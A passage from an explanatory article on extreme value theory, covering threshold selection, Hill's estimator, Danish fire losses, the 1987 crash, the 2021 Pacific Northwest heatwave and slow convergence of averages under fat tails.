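| 0.7 | 1.4 | 113 | 371 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 192 | 1,883 |
| 1 | 1 | 255 | infinite |

At the 99% level, shape parameters ξ of 0.5 and 0.7 give values at risk of 22 and 25. About ten of the 1,000 losses should lie above that level, so the data limit how far the estimates can differ. Only about one should lie above the 99.9% level, so the estimate there depends heavily on ξ. Expected shortfall is even more sensitive to ξ.

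The last row of the table reflects the condition that the mean is finite only if the tail exponent, here 1/ξ, exceeds 1 (Embrechts, Frey and McNeil, 2005, *The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method*). When ξ is 1 or more, the mean excess above every threshold and the expected shortfall at every level are infinite. Software has to check for this, because with ξ = 1.1 in the example, the formula for expected shortfall returns about −€3,355 million, which is meaningless.

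Fifty exceedances give only a rough estimate of the shape ξ. For k exceedances, the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately (1 + ξ)/√k. With ξ = 0.5 and k = 50 it is 0.21, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.92, which covers most of the table. The table somewhat exaggerates the resulting uncertainty, because in a real fit a higher estimate of ξ tends to come with a lower estimate of σ. But the standard error comes from a large-sample approximation, which Belzile and Davison warn may be poor in small samples.

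Uncertainty about how many losses exceed u matters little by comparison. A Poisson count of 50 has a standard deviation of about 7, or 14%. When ξ is 0.5, a 14% change in the count changes the 99.9% value at risk by about 7%.

We can also use the standard error formula to work out how much data it takes to tell whether a mean exists. For a shape estimate of 0.9 to be two standard errors below 1, the standard error has to be 0.05, which requires about 1,440 exceedances. If one loss in twenty exceeds the threshold, that means a record of nearly 29,000 losses, which does not exist for wars or pandemics.

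### Choosing the threshold

Choosing the threshold u involves the same trade-off as choosing the block length. A low threshold biases the estimates by including ordinary values, and a high one makes them imprecise because few observations remain. Arian and colleagues describe a simple rule, which they trace to William DuMouchel in 1983, that sets the threshold at the 95th percentile, as in the insurer's example. Belzile and Davison object to fixed proportions because the share of data above the threshold ought to shrink as the sample grows.

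A common aid is the mean excess plot. For each candidate threshold v, the analyst averages the excesses over v and plots the result against v. If a GPD holds above u and ξ is below 1, the true mean excess is

[σ + ξ(v − u)]/(1 − ξ)

This is a straight line in v with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). An upward slope indicates a fat tail, a level line an exponential tail, and a downward slope a tail with an upper limit. In the insurer's example with ξ = 0.5, the slope is 1. Losses above €10 million exceed €10 million by an average of €10 million, and losses above €20 million exceed €20 million by an average of €20 million. The analyst looks for the lowest threshold above which the plot is roughly straight. The right-hand end is erratic because each point there averages only a few losses. If ξ is 1 or more, the true mean excess is infinite, but the plot still shows finite averages.

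A related plot shows the estimate of ξ at each threshold u. The estimates should be roughly constant once u is high enough, but neighbouring estimates share most of their data, so they can look stable merely because they are correlated.

In 1975 Bruce Hill proposed a simpler estimate of ξ for fat tails. If the tail is exactly Pareto above u, the logarithm of X/u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, which is ξ. The Hill estimator is therefore the average of ln(X/u) over the observations above u, where u is usually the next-largest observation. Suppose the largest losses are 60, 30, 20, 15 and 12, and the next is 10. With u = 10, the ratios are 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2. Their logarithms average 0.83, which is the estimate of ξ, so α is about 1.2.

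Hill's estimator has a standard error of about ξ/√k, a third of the maximum likelihood figure when ξ is 0.5. The extra precision comes from assuming a pure Pareto tail, and the estimator cannot return zero or a negative value. The estimate also changes if a constant is added to every loss. Adding 10 to all six losses in the example cuts it from 0.83 to 0.53, but would not affect a GPD fit because the excesses stay the same. Analysts plot the estimate against the number of observations used and look for a level stretch. Belzile and Davison call this notoriously difficult because the curve can be so rough.

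Rainfall data from Padua show how much the choice of estimator can matter. Belzile and Davison applied many threshold selection methods to a record of 3,311 summer days with more than 2 millimetres of rain between 1878 and 2016. Methods using maximum likelihood gave thresholds from 14 to 53 millimetres, leaving between 663 and 34 exceedances. Their shape estimates ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but their 100-year levels stayed between 108 and 125 millimetres. Methods based on Hill's estimator mostly gave levels between 107 and 180 millimetres, with outliers at 48 and 348. The agreement among the likelihood fits is encouraging, although estimating a 100-year level from 139 years of data requires little extrapolation.

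### Automated selection

Reading plots is subjective, and impractical for someone with hundreds of series to analyse. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023) propose an automatic method in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*. For each candidate threshold, the method draws 100 samples with replacement from the observed excesses and fits a GPD to each. It then measures the average absolute gap between the quantiles of each sample and those of its fitted distribution, at 500 evenly spaced probabilities, and selects the threshold with the smallest average gap. The gaps are large if the threshold is too low, because the GPD fits badly, or too high, because small samples vary so much.

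In simulations with a known true threshold, this method located the threshold more accurately than the two best existing methods. But in three of the four main test cases, the density jumped at the true threshold, which makes the threshold easier to find. Belzile and Davison consider such spliced distributions an unrealistic basis for comparison, because real data rarely change so abruptly. In the fourth case, where the density was continuous, the new method located the threshold only slightly better than its closest rival. It still estimated extreme quantiles considerably better. For a value with an exceedance probability of 1 in 100,000, its typical error was 3.0, compared with 4.5 and 5.6 for the other two.

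Murphy and colleagues also measured the effect of treating the chosen threshold as if it were known. In the continuous case, intervals that should have contained that 1-in-100,000 value 95% of the time did so only 79% of the time. They then repeated the procedure on resampled data, choosing a new threshold each time, so that the intervals also reflected uncertainty about the threshold. Coverage rose to 94%, and the intervals became about 60% wider on average. With normally distributed data, for which the GPD approximation improves very slowly as u rises, the same correction raised coverage only from 51% to 76% for a 1-in-200,000 value.

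They applied the method to a data set known to be difficult, 154 peak flows above 65 cubic metres per second on the River Nidd in northern England between 1934 and 1969. Low thresholds give ξ of about 0.5, which would mean an infinite variance, while high ones give about −0.5, which would mean a finite upper limit. The automatic method set the threshold at 67, near the bottom of the data, and estimated ξ at 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.46. Another method set it at 149, which leaves about fifteen peaks and gives an interval from −1.00 to 0.70.

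Belzile and Davison compared more than forty procedures and found none that was best for every distribution. Many automatic methods returned the lowest threshold available, as Murphy and colleagues' method did for the Padua rainfall. Belzile and Davison suggest that the search for a correct threshold may be misguided, since most distributions change gradually from their centre to their tail. They also found that maximum likelihood performs worse once ξ reaches 0.5, but add that such tails are rare in applications. Such tails are common, however, among the losses that concern Cirillo and Taleb. The exponents below 1 that Chen and Wang collected for nuclear accidents and cyber losses correspond to a ξ above 1, whereas Murphy and colleagues' four main test cases used a ξ of only 0.1 or −0.05.

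### Danish fire losses, 1980–1990

*Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) explains that tail estimates matter most to reinsurers, which cover the largest claims of other insurers. A reinsurer may agree, for example, to pay the part of each loss between 50 and 200 million kroner. In *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, McNeil (1997) considered how to price such a contract, using 2,156 Danish fire losses of more than 1 million kroner in 1985 prices. Only six of them fell between 50 and 200 million, and the largest was 263 million.

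The mean excess plot sloped upwards and straightened above 10 million, and perhaps again above 20 million. With a threshold of 10 million there were 109 exceedances, and McNeil estimated ξ at 0.50 and the scale at 6.98 million. The standard error of ξ was 0.14, as the formula (1 + ξ)/√k predicts. McNeil then repeated the analysis with other thresholds and with small changes to the data:

| Threshold (million kroner) | Exceedances | ξ (standard error) | 99.5% quantile | 99.9% quantile | 99.99% quantile |
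|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 532 | 0.67 (0.07) | 44 | 129 | 603 |
| 4 | 362 | 0.72 (0.09) | 46 | 147 | 770 |
| 5 | 254 | 0.63 (0.10) | 43 | 122 | 524 |
| 10 | 109 | 0.50 (0.14) | 40 | 95 | 306 |
| 20 | 36 | 0.68 (0.28) | 38 | 103 | 477 |
| 10, largest loss removed | 108 | 0.39 (0.13) | 37 | 77 | 201 |
| 10, loss of 350 added | 110 | 0.60 (0.15) | 44 | 118 | 469 |

About eleven of the 2,156 recorded losses should exceed the 99.5% quantile, and estimates of that quantile from the unaltered data differ by no more than about a fifth. Probably no recorded loss had reached the 99.99% quantile, and the highest estimate of it is two and a half times the lowest. Removing one loss lowers the estimated 99.99% quantile from 306 to 201 million, and adding one of 350 million raises it to 469 million. Changes to smaller losses had much less effect. McNeil therefore advises checking the largest observations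 carefully and never discarding them as outliers.

Fits with similar values at risk can have very different expected shortfalls. The thresholds of 10 and 20 million give 99.9% quantiles of 95 and 103 million, but the formula above gives expected shortfalls of about 192 and 312 million. Most of that difference comes from the increase in ξ from 0.50 to 0.68, which is well within the standard error.

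The estimates are still better than those from fitting a single curve to all the losses. A lognormal distribution gave a 99.99% quantile of 239 million and an ordinary Pareto distribution gave 1,453 million. The lognormal tail was slightly too thin for the very largest losses, while the Pareto seemed to overestimate their probability. McNeil regarded the GPD estimates as the best available from parametric models. Resnick's published response, *Discussion of the Danish Data on Large Fire Insurance Losses*, describes other statistical techniques that can support McNeil's conclusions.

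The expected payment per recorded loss on the contract covering 50 to 200 million was 0.13 million kroner with a threshold of 10 million and 0.24 million with a threshold of 4 million. McNeil notes that a cautious reinsurer might prefer the lower threshold even though the GPD fits less well above it, while a reinsurer facing competition might prefer the higher one because it makes the product cheaper. Because the contract caps each payment at 150 million, the expected payment is finite for any ξ, even if the mean of the underlying loss is infinite.

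McNeil assumes that fire losses are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. He considers this plausible as a first approximation, but notes that fires may be more common in summer and that buildings may become more expensive or safer over time. Cirillo and Taleb later also fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to pandemic deaths, for which there are far fewer data.

### Block maxima and exceedances compared

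Bücher and Zhou (2018) compare block maxima with threshold exceedances in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* and conclude, "There is no winner." Researchers have generally regarded exceedances as more efficient because using only block maxima wastes data.

For independent observations, the better method depends on how quickly each approximation improves, which varies with the underlying distribution. If the data follow an exact Pareto distribution, every observation can enter the GPD fit, and the error in ξ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. Block maxima from the same distribution only approximately follow a GEV, and their error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much. Block maxima do better if the data follow an exact Fréchet distribution, because even a block of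 one observation follows a GEV, while the excesses over a threshold only approximately follow a GPD.

Often the two methods improve at the same rate, so they must be compared on bias and variance. When the number of blocks equals the number of exceedances, block maxima give estimates of ξ with lower variance but more bias. Dombry and Ferreira found that maximum likelihood applied to exceedances balances the two better, but their result covers only ξ between −0.5 and 0.5. That range excludes most of the estimates for the Danish fires and any quantity with an infinite mean.

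When extremes cluster in time, the choice between threshold exceedances and yearly maxima depends on what the analyst wants to know. If a river exceeds a given level on 0.1% of days, it does so on 0.365 days a year on average. If days were independent, about 31% of years would include at least one such day. If high water always lasted three days, there would be only 0.12 episodes a year, and about 11% of years would include one. The analyst can estimate the 0.1% directly from exceedances and the 11% directly from yearly maxima. Converting one into the other requires the extremal index, which is roughly 1 divided by the average number of exceedances in a cluster. Estimates of this index are often quite variable.

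Bücher and Zhou therefore recommend exceedances for estimating quantiles of the observations themselves, such as the value at risk of a daily return, and block maxima for return levels. Clustering also makes estimates from exceedances less precise, because three high days in a row carry less information than three separate floods. The maxima of long blocks, by contrast, are usually far enough apart to treat as independent. Many analysts keep only the peak of each cluster, the practice that gave the peaks-over-threshold method its name. When only yearly maxima are available, block maxima are the only option.

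## What the theory assumes and how far it can extrapolate

In their basic form, the block maxima and threshold exceedance methods both assume that observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The blocks must be long enough, or the threshold high enough, for the limiting formula to be accurate. Both methods also assume that the processes behind the recorded extremes will produce the larger ones in the future. Real data usually violate at least one of these assumptions. Sometimes this only makes confidence intervals too narrow, but in June 2021, temperatures in the Pacific Northwest exceeded the upper limits that fitted models had implied.

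### Extremes that arrive in clusters

When extremes cluster in a series that is otherwise stable over time, the largest of n observations approximately follows

P(Mₙ ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(nθ)

where θ, the extremal index, lies between 0 and 1. With θ = 0.5, the maximum of 1,000 observations behaves like the maximum of 500 independent ones. An analyst who ignores clustering will expect too many separate episodes, as in the river example, and will overrate the data. If 50 exceedances form only 20 clusters, the standard error of ξ is closer to 0.34 than to the 0.21 calculated earlier for ξ = 0.5.

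The usual fix is declustering, which keeps only the peak of each cluster. This requires a rule for when a cluster ends, such as three days below the threshold. The analyst must choose the length of that gap by judgement, and the retained peaks do not show how long each episode lasted.

An extrapolation can be accurate even when the observations are dependent. In *Extreme Value Theory as a Risk Management Tool*, Embrechts, Resnick and Samorodnitsky (1999) simulated 99,000 values of a series in which large movements tend to follow large movements, with an extremal index of 0.835. They used the first 10,000 values to estimate how often the series would exceed several high levels, then checked the estimates against the other 89,000. They predicted 159 exceedances of 10 per million values and observed a rate of 180. For exceedances of 20, they predicted 10.9 per million and observed 11.2, though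 the observed rate is based on a single exceedance. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, the probability of exceeding 10 would be about 5 in 10 trillion.

A bank also wants to know tomorrow's risk, which depends on today's market volatility. In *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, McNeil and Frey (1999) write each day's loss as X = μ + σZ, where μ is the expected loss, σ the current volatility and Z a random shock. They estimate σ with a GARCH model, in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and on the difference between yesterday's loss and its μ. Dividing each day's difference by its σ leaves residuals that are roughly independent but still fat-tailed, and they fit a GPD to the largest 100 of every 1,000. Tomorrow's value at risk is then μ + σz, where z is the chosen quantile of the residuals, so the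 estimate rises and falls with volatility.

In tests on historical returns, this method gave better one-day estimates than either extreme value theory without the volatility model or GARCH with normal shocks. Danielsson and de Vries, in *Value at Risk and Extreme Returns*, favoured estimating the tail without regard to current volatility. McNeil and Frey accept that the long-run distribution is the right one for other purposes, such as estimating how large a daily loss to expect once in five years.

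### Distributions that change

A return level estimated from the past applies to next year only if next year resembles the years in the record. Where there is a trend, analysts commonly let one or more GEV parameters depend on a covariate, such as global mean temperature. The return level then applies to the climate of a particular year.

The effect of a trend depends strongly on the shape of the tail. Suppose the location in the earlier rainfall example rises from 50 to 60 while the scale stays at 15. The old 100-year level becomes a 76-year level if ξ is 0.2, a 52-year level if ξ is 0 and a 24-year level if ξ is −0.2. Tails with an upper limit are the most sensitive because their exceedance probability drops to zero over a short distance. Heat extremes usually have such tails, so moderate warming can make a very rare temperature many times more likely.

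Another approach lets the frequency of extremes change while the shape of their distribution stays the same. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak, 2025) applies it to 4,055 records of economic losses from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union between 1980 and 2023. The share of very large losses in these records fell over time because their yearly number stayed fairly stable while the total number of recorded losses grew. Pacifici and colleagues think this growth probably reflects both better reporting and an increase in small and medium losses. Under a fixed distribution, a loss at least as bad as the worst 1% in the past would lie between about €5 billion and €37 billion with 95% probability. With changing frequencies, the range for 2025 was about €4 billion to €34 billion. The uncertainty about the size of a single extreme loss is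 far larger than the difference between the two models.

Each covariate adds parameters to a model fitted to few extremes, and a forecast requires the covariate's future value. Most analysts hold ξ constant because a trend in it is nearly impossible to estimate, not because they know it is constant. A smooth trend also fails to capture sudden changes. Arian and colleagues calculated which threshold would have best matched subsequent losses on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and found that this threshold shifted sharply in the 2007–08 financial crisis.

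### Limits not yet reached

For some distributions, the limiting formula is accurate even for fairly small samples. Embrechts, Resnick and Samorodnitsky take 100 insurance claims from an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. The exact probability that the largest claim is at least 50 is 0.4914, and the Gumbel limit gives 0.4902. For a largest claim of at least 100, both calculations give 0.00453.

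Normal maxima converge much more slowly. For blocks of 1,000 standard normal draws, the Gumbel limit predicts that the maximum will exceed 5.14 standard deviations in one block out of 1,000, but it actually does so in only about one out of 7,300. With a million draws per block, the maximum exceeds the level calculated the same way in only about one block out of 2,600.

Estimating ξ instead of fixing it at zero removes much of this error. Near the typical maximum of 1,000 draws, the normal tail curves like the tail of a GEV with ξ of about −0.08. This GEV gives a level of 4.65 standard deviations, which the maximum exceeds once in about 620 blocks. But it also has an upper limit of 6.7 standard deviations, while the normal distribution has none. The fitted ξ describes the tail near the data, but the upper limit it implies may not exist.

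The same thing can happen with fat tails. The series that Embrechts, Resnick and Samorodnitsky simulated has a tail exponent of about 4.7, but they estimated 3.9 from both the first 10,000 values and all 99,000. Their predictions worked because the tail falls at roughly that slower rate over the levels they tested. At much higher levels, the estimate would overstate the probability of an exceedance.

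Longer blocks or a higher threshold reduce this bias, but even a large sample does not guarantee accuracy at every level. Makarov shows in *Extreme value theory and high quantile convergence* that, for a wide class of distributions, the relative error of the estimated quantiles does not shrink uniformly across the tail. The estimated mean also does not converge in general.

### Why the error grows with distance

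Suppose the fitted tail is correct apart from a small error in ξ. When ξ is positive, the m-year return level grows roughly in proportion to m^ξ, so an error of 0.1 multiplies the level by about m^0.1. That factor is 1.3 for the 10-year level, 1.6 for the 100-year level, 2 for the 1,000-year level and 2.5 for the 10,000-year level. An error of this size would show up against the observations within the range of the data, but there are no observations beyond that range to correct the curve.

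*An Application of Extreme Value Theory for Measuring Financial Risk* (Gilli and Këllezi, 2006) gives confidence intervals for daily losses on the S&P 500. The first two rows come from a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) fitted to the 158 days with losses above 2.2%, and the third from a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution fitted to 45 yearly maxima.

| Daily loss on the S&P 500 | Estimate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
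|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, 1% | 2.40 | 2.36–2.45 |
| Expected shortfall, 1% | 3.41 | 3.15–4.02 |
| 10-year return level | 6.41 | 4.74–11.00 |

The width of the interval rises from 4% of the estimate to 25% and then to 98%. Some of the last increase comes from using yearly maxima, which leaves fewer data points. The interval for the 10-year level is lopsided because the data rule out low values much more firmly than high ones.

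Gilli and Këllezi put the 100-year level at 21.27%, close to the fall of 22.90% on 19 October 1987. (These are logarithmic returns; the ordinary percentage fall was 20.5%.) The agreement is weaker support for the estimate than it appears, because the crash is one of the 45 maxima used to fit the model. Their 95% interval for ξ runs from 0.26 to 0.77. If the location and scale stay at their estimated values, raising ξ from the bottom of that interval to the top raises the 100-year level from about 11% to 44%.

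Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005), in *Maxima and Worst Cases*, set a harder test by fitting a GEV to the yearly maxima available on the evening of Friday 16 October 1987, one trading day before the crash. The index had fallen 5.25% that day, its largest one-day fall since 1962. They estimated ξ at 0.33 from 28 maxima, with a standard error of 0.21. The fitted model gave a 2.7% probability that the following year's maximum would exceed all previous ones, and a 40-year return level of 6.83%.

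On the Monday the index fell 20.5%, three times that level. Under the fitted parameters, a fall of that size has a return period of about 1,000 years. Raising ξ by one standard error cuts this to about 165 years, and lowering ξ by the same amount increases it to about 144,000 years. On the Friday evening, a forecaster could honestly have said that such a fall was possible and that its probability was uncertain by a factor of several hundred. Other estimates of the S&P 500's tail also fell short of the crash. Aboura reports that one by Jondeau and Rockinger, published in 2003, implied a possible drop of 9.79%.

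### The Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021

On 29 June 2021 the temperature in Lytton, British Columbia, reached 49.6 °C, a Canadian record. The heatwave killed an estimated 619 people in the province and about 300 in Washington and Oregon. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) averaged daily maximum temperatures over an area that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver, and took the hottest day of each year. The 2021 value was 39.7 °C, and the previous record was 34.0 °C.

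Two research groups had fitted GEV distributions to pre-2021 temperatures, allowing for global warming. Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) report in *Explaining the unexplainable* that the upper limits of both fits lay below the hottest temperatures of 2021. The models therefore gave the event a probability of zero. Estimating ξ from the data did not help here, although it had made the Venezuelan rainfall look much less surprising.

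The upper limit, μ − σ/ξ, is very sensitive to ξ. It is 3.3 scale units above the location when ξ is −0.3, 5 units when ξ is −0.2, and 10 units when ξ is −0.1. Estimates of ξ from fifty to seventy years of data are commonly off by 0.1. A fitted limit is therefore a poor estimate of the highest physically possible temperature, and can easily be too low when the record is short.

Philip and colleagues included the 2021 value in their fit. Assuming the heatwave came from the same distribution as earlier ones, they estimated its return period to be on the order of 1,000 years in today's climate. They combined observations with climate models and concluded that warming had made such an event at least 150 times more likely. The heatwave was also about 2 °C hotter than a 1,000-year heatwave would have been in 1850–1900. If global warming reached 2 °C, 0.8 °C more than in 2021, a 1,000-year heatwave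 would be another degree hotter.

The figure of 2 °C is more robust than the other two. Philip and colleagues assume that warming shifts the location of the GEV but not its scale or shape, so every return level moves by the same amount and an error in the return period hardly affects the figure. The factor of 150 depends much more on the far tail. However, Zhang and colleagues cite simulations with regional weather models, by Bercos-Hickey and colleagues, in which human influence added about 1 °C instead of 2 °C.

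Both including the event in the fit and leaving it out cause problems. Leaving it out discards the most informative observation in the record, which McNeil warned against with the Danish fires. Including it makes the event look more common than it is, because researchers chose to study this region in this year only after seeing the temperatures. Bercos-Hickey and colleagues found that including it also worsened the fit. The p-values of their goodness-of-fit tests were generally above 0.2 without the event, but fell below 0.05 at many stations with it. The 2021 temperatures may have come from a different distribution. But one heatwave affected all the stations at once, so the failed tests are not independent evidence, and a single extreme outlier will often make a correct model fit badly.

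Philip and colleagues describe two possible explanations for the heatwave. It may have been very bad luck, an event that would have been rare in any climate and that warming made hotter. Or several processes may have reinforced one another, so that it did not belong to the same statistical population as earlier heatwaves. They assume the first explanation and leave the second for further research.

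The meteorological evidence lies between the two. Zhang and colleagues explain that an unusual flow of moist air across the Pacific had heated the air over the region before high pressure compressed and heated it further. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes ingredients that past heatwaves shared, several of them exceptionally strong. Zhang and colleagues also cite a large set of climate simulations in which temperatures as far above average as those of 2021 occurred with a return period of about 100,000 years. A known mechanism could therefore produce the event, but a record of seventy summers contained almost no information about such an extreme combination.

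Zhang and colleagues tried to learn more from the temperatures before 2021 by analysing 438 weather stations together. Single-station fits ignore that neighbouring stations have similar climates and experience the same heatwaves. The model also accounts for greenhouse gases, drought, urban growth and El Niño, and uses only temperatures from 1950 to 2020. More than 96% of the station temperatures observed in 2021 fall below its central estimates of the upper limits.

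This is a modest improvement. An upper limit above 40 °C means that 40 °C is possible under the model, but it doesn't show that the model gives it the right probability. Zhang and colleagues designed the model after the heatwave, knowing that the earlier fits had failed. One of its covariates is a drought index for the same summer, which nobody could have known years ahead.

### The dispute over financial risk

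By the late 1990s, many researchers were promoting extreme value theory as a way to measure the risk of large financial losses. Diebold, Schuermann and Stroughair (1998), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities in the Use of Extreme Value Theory in Risk Management*, called this optimism "partly appropriate but also partly exaggerated", and thought that much of the theory's potential remained unrealised. They described pitfalls in using the theory and showed how to avoid some of them. The central idea of McNeil and Frey's method is to apply extreme value theory to the residuals of a volatility model, and they acknowledge that Diebold, Schuermann and Stroughair had proposed this independently.

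Later research by Ralf Kellner of the University of Regensburg and colleagues found that using the theory to set capital requirements may involve more model risk than traditional methods, according to *Extreme value theory has hidden risks, research finds*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. Model risk is the danger of relying on a model that is wrong or badly estimated. The range of 165 to 144,000 years for the 1987 crash suggests how serious this risk can be.

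The main argument for extrapolating beyond recorded losses is that insurers have to do it anyway. Embrechts, Resnick and Samorodnitsky begin with the yearly loss ratios of earthquake insurance in California, which compare claims with premiums. The highest ratio from 1971 to 1993 was 129.8. In 1994, the year of the Northridge earthquake, it was 2,272.7. An insurer setting prices in 1993 needed to estimate the probability of ratios above 129.8, and every available method implied some estimate. Historical frequencies alone would have implied a probability of zero. A normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the 23 recorded ratios would have put the 1994 value more than 80 standard deviations above the mean.

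Hill's estimator, applied to the five largest of those ratios, gives ξ of about 0.96 and a return period for the 1994 value of roughly 1,000 years. Five observations are too few for a precise figure, and changing ξ by one standard error either way gives return periods from about 190 to 80,000 years. Still, the insurer would have learned from this calculation in 1993 that a loss many times the record was a realistic possibility, which the two alternatives would have hidden.

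The same reasoning applies to dykes. *Extreme-value Statistics* (2024) reports about one major storm tide per century in the Netherlands on average. A government that doesn't estimate the 10,000-year water level must still choose a height for its dykes, and that height implies a probability of flooding. Extreme value theory makes the assumptions behind that probability explicit, so other people can check them. McNeil and Frey claim only that the theory permits "some extrapolation" beyond the data, with care.

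This reply justifies using the theory only where the alternatives are worse. Danielsson and de Vries compared methods on portfolios of shares and options. For losses with a probability of 5%, RiskMetrics, a standard volatility model from the bank J. P. Morgan, did best. For the largest and least likely losses, RiskMetrics underestimated the risk, and their own method, which models the tail separately, did better. The theory is therefore most useful where its estimates are least certain, which is a good reason to report a range with the best estimate.

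### Timing, causes and new kinds of event

A fitted tail gives a form for the probabilities of large values and, with its confidence intervals, a range for their size, but not the date when one will occur. The model fitted on 16 October 1987 did not indicate that the record would be broken on the next trading day. Zhang and colleagues note that weather services predicted the extreme temperatures of June 2021 several days in advance. The services could do this because they simulated the atmosphere from its current state, which a distribution of yearly maxima does not include.

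The fit also does not identify causes. Philip and colleagues had to specify how warming affects the GEV before they could estimate warming's contribution, and they used climate models as an independent check. A fit to the same temperatures without a covariate would have produced a return period but no information about warming.

The theory is most limited when the next disaster has a cause that none of the recorded ones had. A century of tide measurements at Hoek van Holland can support an estimate of the highest storm surge, but it contains no information about the probability that saboteurs will breach a dyke in calm weather. A longer tide record or a better estimate of ξ would not change that. The analyst would need evidence about sabotage, and would have to add its probability to that of a storm flood.

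## The argument against forecasting the mean of a fat-tailed quantity

Extreme value theory can give a forecaster a rough estimate of a tail. When the tail is very fat, Cirillo's section of the review by Petropoulos and colleagues advises against going on to forecast the mean, and Taleb and colleagues give the reasoning at greater length. They argue that a forecaster can learn a mean from past data only if the law of large numbers works. The law fails when the tail exponent α is 1 or less, because the mean is infinite, and when α is between 1 and 2 it can require more data than anyone has. Finite samples also behave worse than the limit theorems suggest, so Cirillo and Taleb extend the caution to any α up to 2.5. They argue that a forecaster can still estimate the tail exponent and use it to manage the risk of extreme outcomes.

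The scope of the first premise changed as the argument developed. Taleb (2020) wrote in a blog post of 11 June that "any forecasting activity" requires the law of large numbers. The later paper with Bar-Yam and Cirillo limits the requirement to forecasts of "the mean (or the parameter)", though Cirillo's section again mentions other quantities. The mathematics supports the claim for the sample average, but gives less support for other ways of estimating a mean and very little for medians.

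### How slowly the sample average converges

The largest of n draws from a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index α is typically about n^(1/α), so it alone contributes about n^(1/α − 1) to the average. If α is below 1, that contribution grows with n. With α = 0.5, doubling the length of the record roughly doubles the typical average, so the average mostly reflects how long people have been keeping records.

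If α is between 1 and 2, the mean exists and the largest draws dominate the error in estimating it. The sum of n draws misses its expected value by an amount of order n^(1/α). Dividing by n gives the error of the average:

error ∝ n^(1/α) / n = n^(−(1 − 1/α))

With a finite variance, the error shrinks as n^(−1/2), so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times the data. Under the formula above, it takes 10^(α/(α − 1)) times the data, which is 1,000 times for α = 1.5 and about 490 million times for α = 1.13, the exponent of the 80/20 distribution. Taleb and colleagues say that with fat tails a forecaster can have a million observations and still make the mistake of generalising from one. The formula roughly supports this, since at α = 1.13 the average of a million observations has an error about five times smaller than that of a single draw, a reduction that takes 24 observations with a normal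 distribution.

The sample average is also usually too low and occasionally far too high, because most samples contain none of the huge values that account for much of the mean. The textbook standard error is not a reliable warning of this error when α is 2 or less, because it uses a standard deviation that is then infinite. Cirillo adds that the same problem undermines attempts to find the best alarm system for disasters, since the calculations rely on averages and variances.

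### Three figures for the same distribution

To illustrate slow convergence, Taleb and colleagues write that the average of an 80/20 Pareto distribution takes 10^14 observations to become as reliable as the average of 30 normal ones. They cite Taleb's book, where the text gives 10^11. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018), an earlier paper, says that the 80/20 case requires over 10^9 "more observations" than the normal.

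A table in the book explains most of the gap. It covers stable distributions, which are the limits of suitably rescaled sums of independent draws. The normal distribution is the case α = 2. The two middle columns below come from that table, and the last comes from the formula above.

| α | Observations to match 30 normal ones, symmetric tails | The same, one long tail | Extra data for a tenfold gain |
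|---|---|---|---|
| 1.125 | 6.09 × 10^12 | 1.86 × 10^14 | × 1 billion |
| 1.25 | 574,634 | 1.88 million | × 100,000 |
| 1.5 | 567 | 737 | × 1,000 |
| 1.75 | 75 | 79 | × 215 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | × 100 |

The paper's 10^14 is the entry for one long tail at α = 1.125, the row closest to the 80/20 case. It is more relevant here than the 10^11 because losses have one long tail. The 10^11 probably comes from the symmetric column, whose entry of 6.09 × 10^12 is about 2 × 10^11 times the normal sample size of 30. If so, the book's text presents that multiple as a number of observations. The 10^9 comes from a different method, which starts from a Pareto distribution and extrapolates from how quickly the error falls over the first observations.

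These figures are rough, because they are very sensitive to the tail exponent α. Raising α from 1.125 to 1.13 cuts the symmetric entry from 6.1 trillion to about 1.6 trillion, and nobody can estimate α that precisely from real losses. But all three figures far exceed the number of losses in any record.

The sample sizes in the lower rows are less extreme. At α = 1.5, 737 observations are equivalent to 30 normal ones, and many insurers have that many claims. The difficulty is extreme only for exponents close to 1, which a single category for everything between 1 and 2 hides. Cirillo's statement that the law "can be extremely slow" in this range is more accurate than the thresholds alone suggest.

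### The threshold of 2.5

When α is above 2, the variance is finite and the error eventually shrinks at the usual rate. Taleb's reason for caution up to 2.5 is that "eventually" may be a long way off. *How Much Data Do You Need?* measures this with a number κ, defined by how the expected absolute error of a sum, M(n), grows with the number of draws:

M(n) = n^(1/(2 − κ)) · M(1)

For the normal distribution, κ is 0, and values near 1 mean that extra data hardly help. For a Pareto distribution with α = 2.5, κ is 0.52 over the first two draws and still 0.34 over the first hundred. Taleb calculates that it takes 543 observations from a Pareto distribution with α = 3 to match 30 from a normal distribution. The same formula gives about 1,100 for α = 2.5.

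These two counts are too high by Taleb's own definition. He treats the two averages as matching when they have the same expected absolute error, given that single draws do. Dividing M(n) by n and setting the result equal to the normal average's error gives n = 30^((2 − κ)/(2 − 2κ)). The paper instead uses 30^(1/(1 − κ)), which is larger whenever κ is above zero. With Taleb's values of κ, the corrected formula gives about 60 observations for α = 3 and 75 for α = 2.5.

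Matching 30 normal observations is little evidence that a forecast is good enough to use, so it helps to check relative error too. For losses that start at zero and follow a generalised Pareto distribution with α = 2.5, the standard deviation is 2.2 times the mean. The standard error of the average therefore falls to 10% of the mean only after 500 observations, compared with 100 for an exponential distribution. A motor insurer can easily collect 500 observations, but researchers studying wars cannot.

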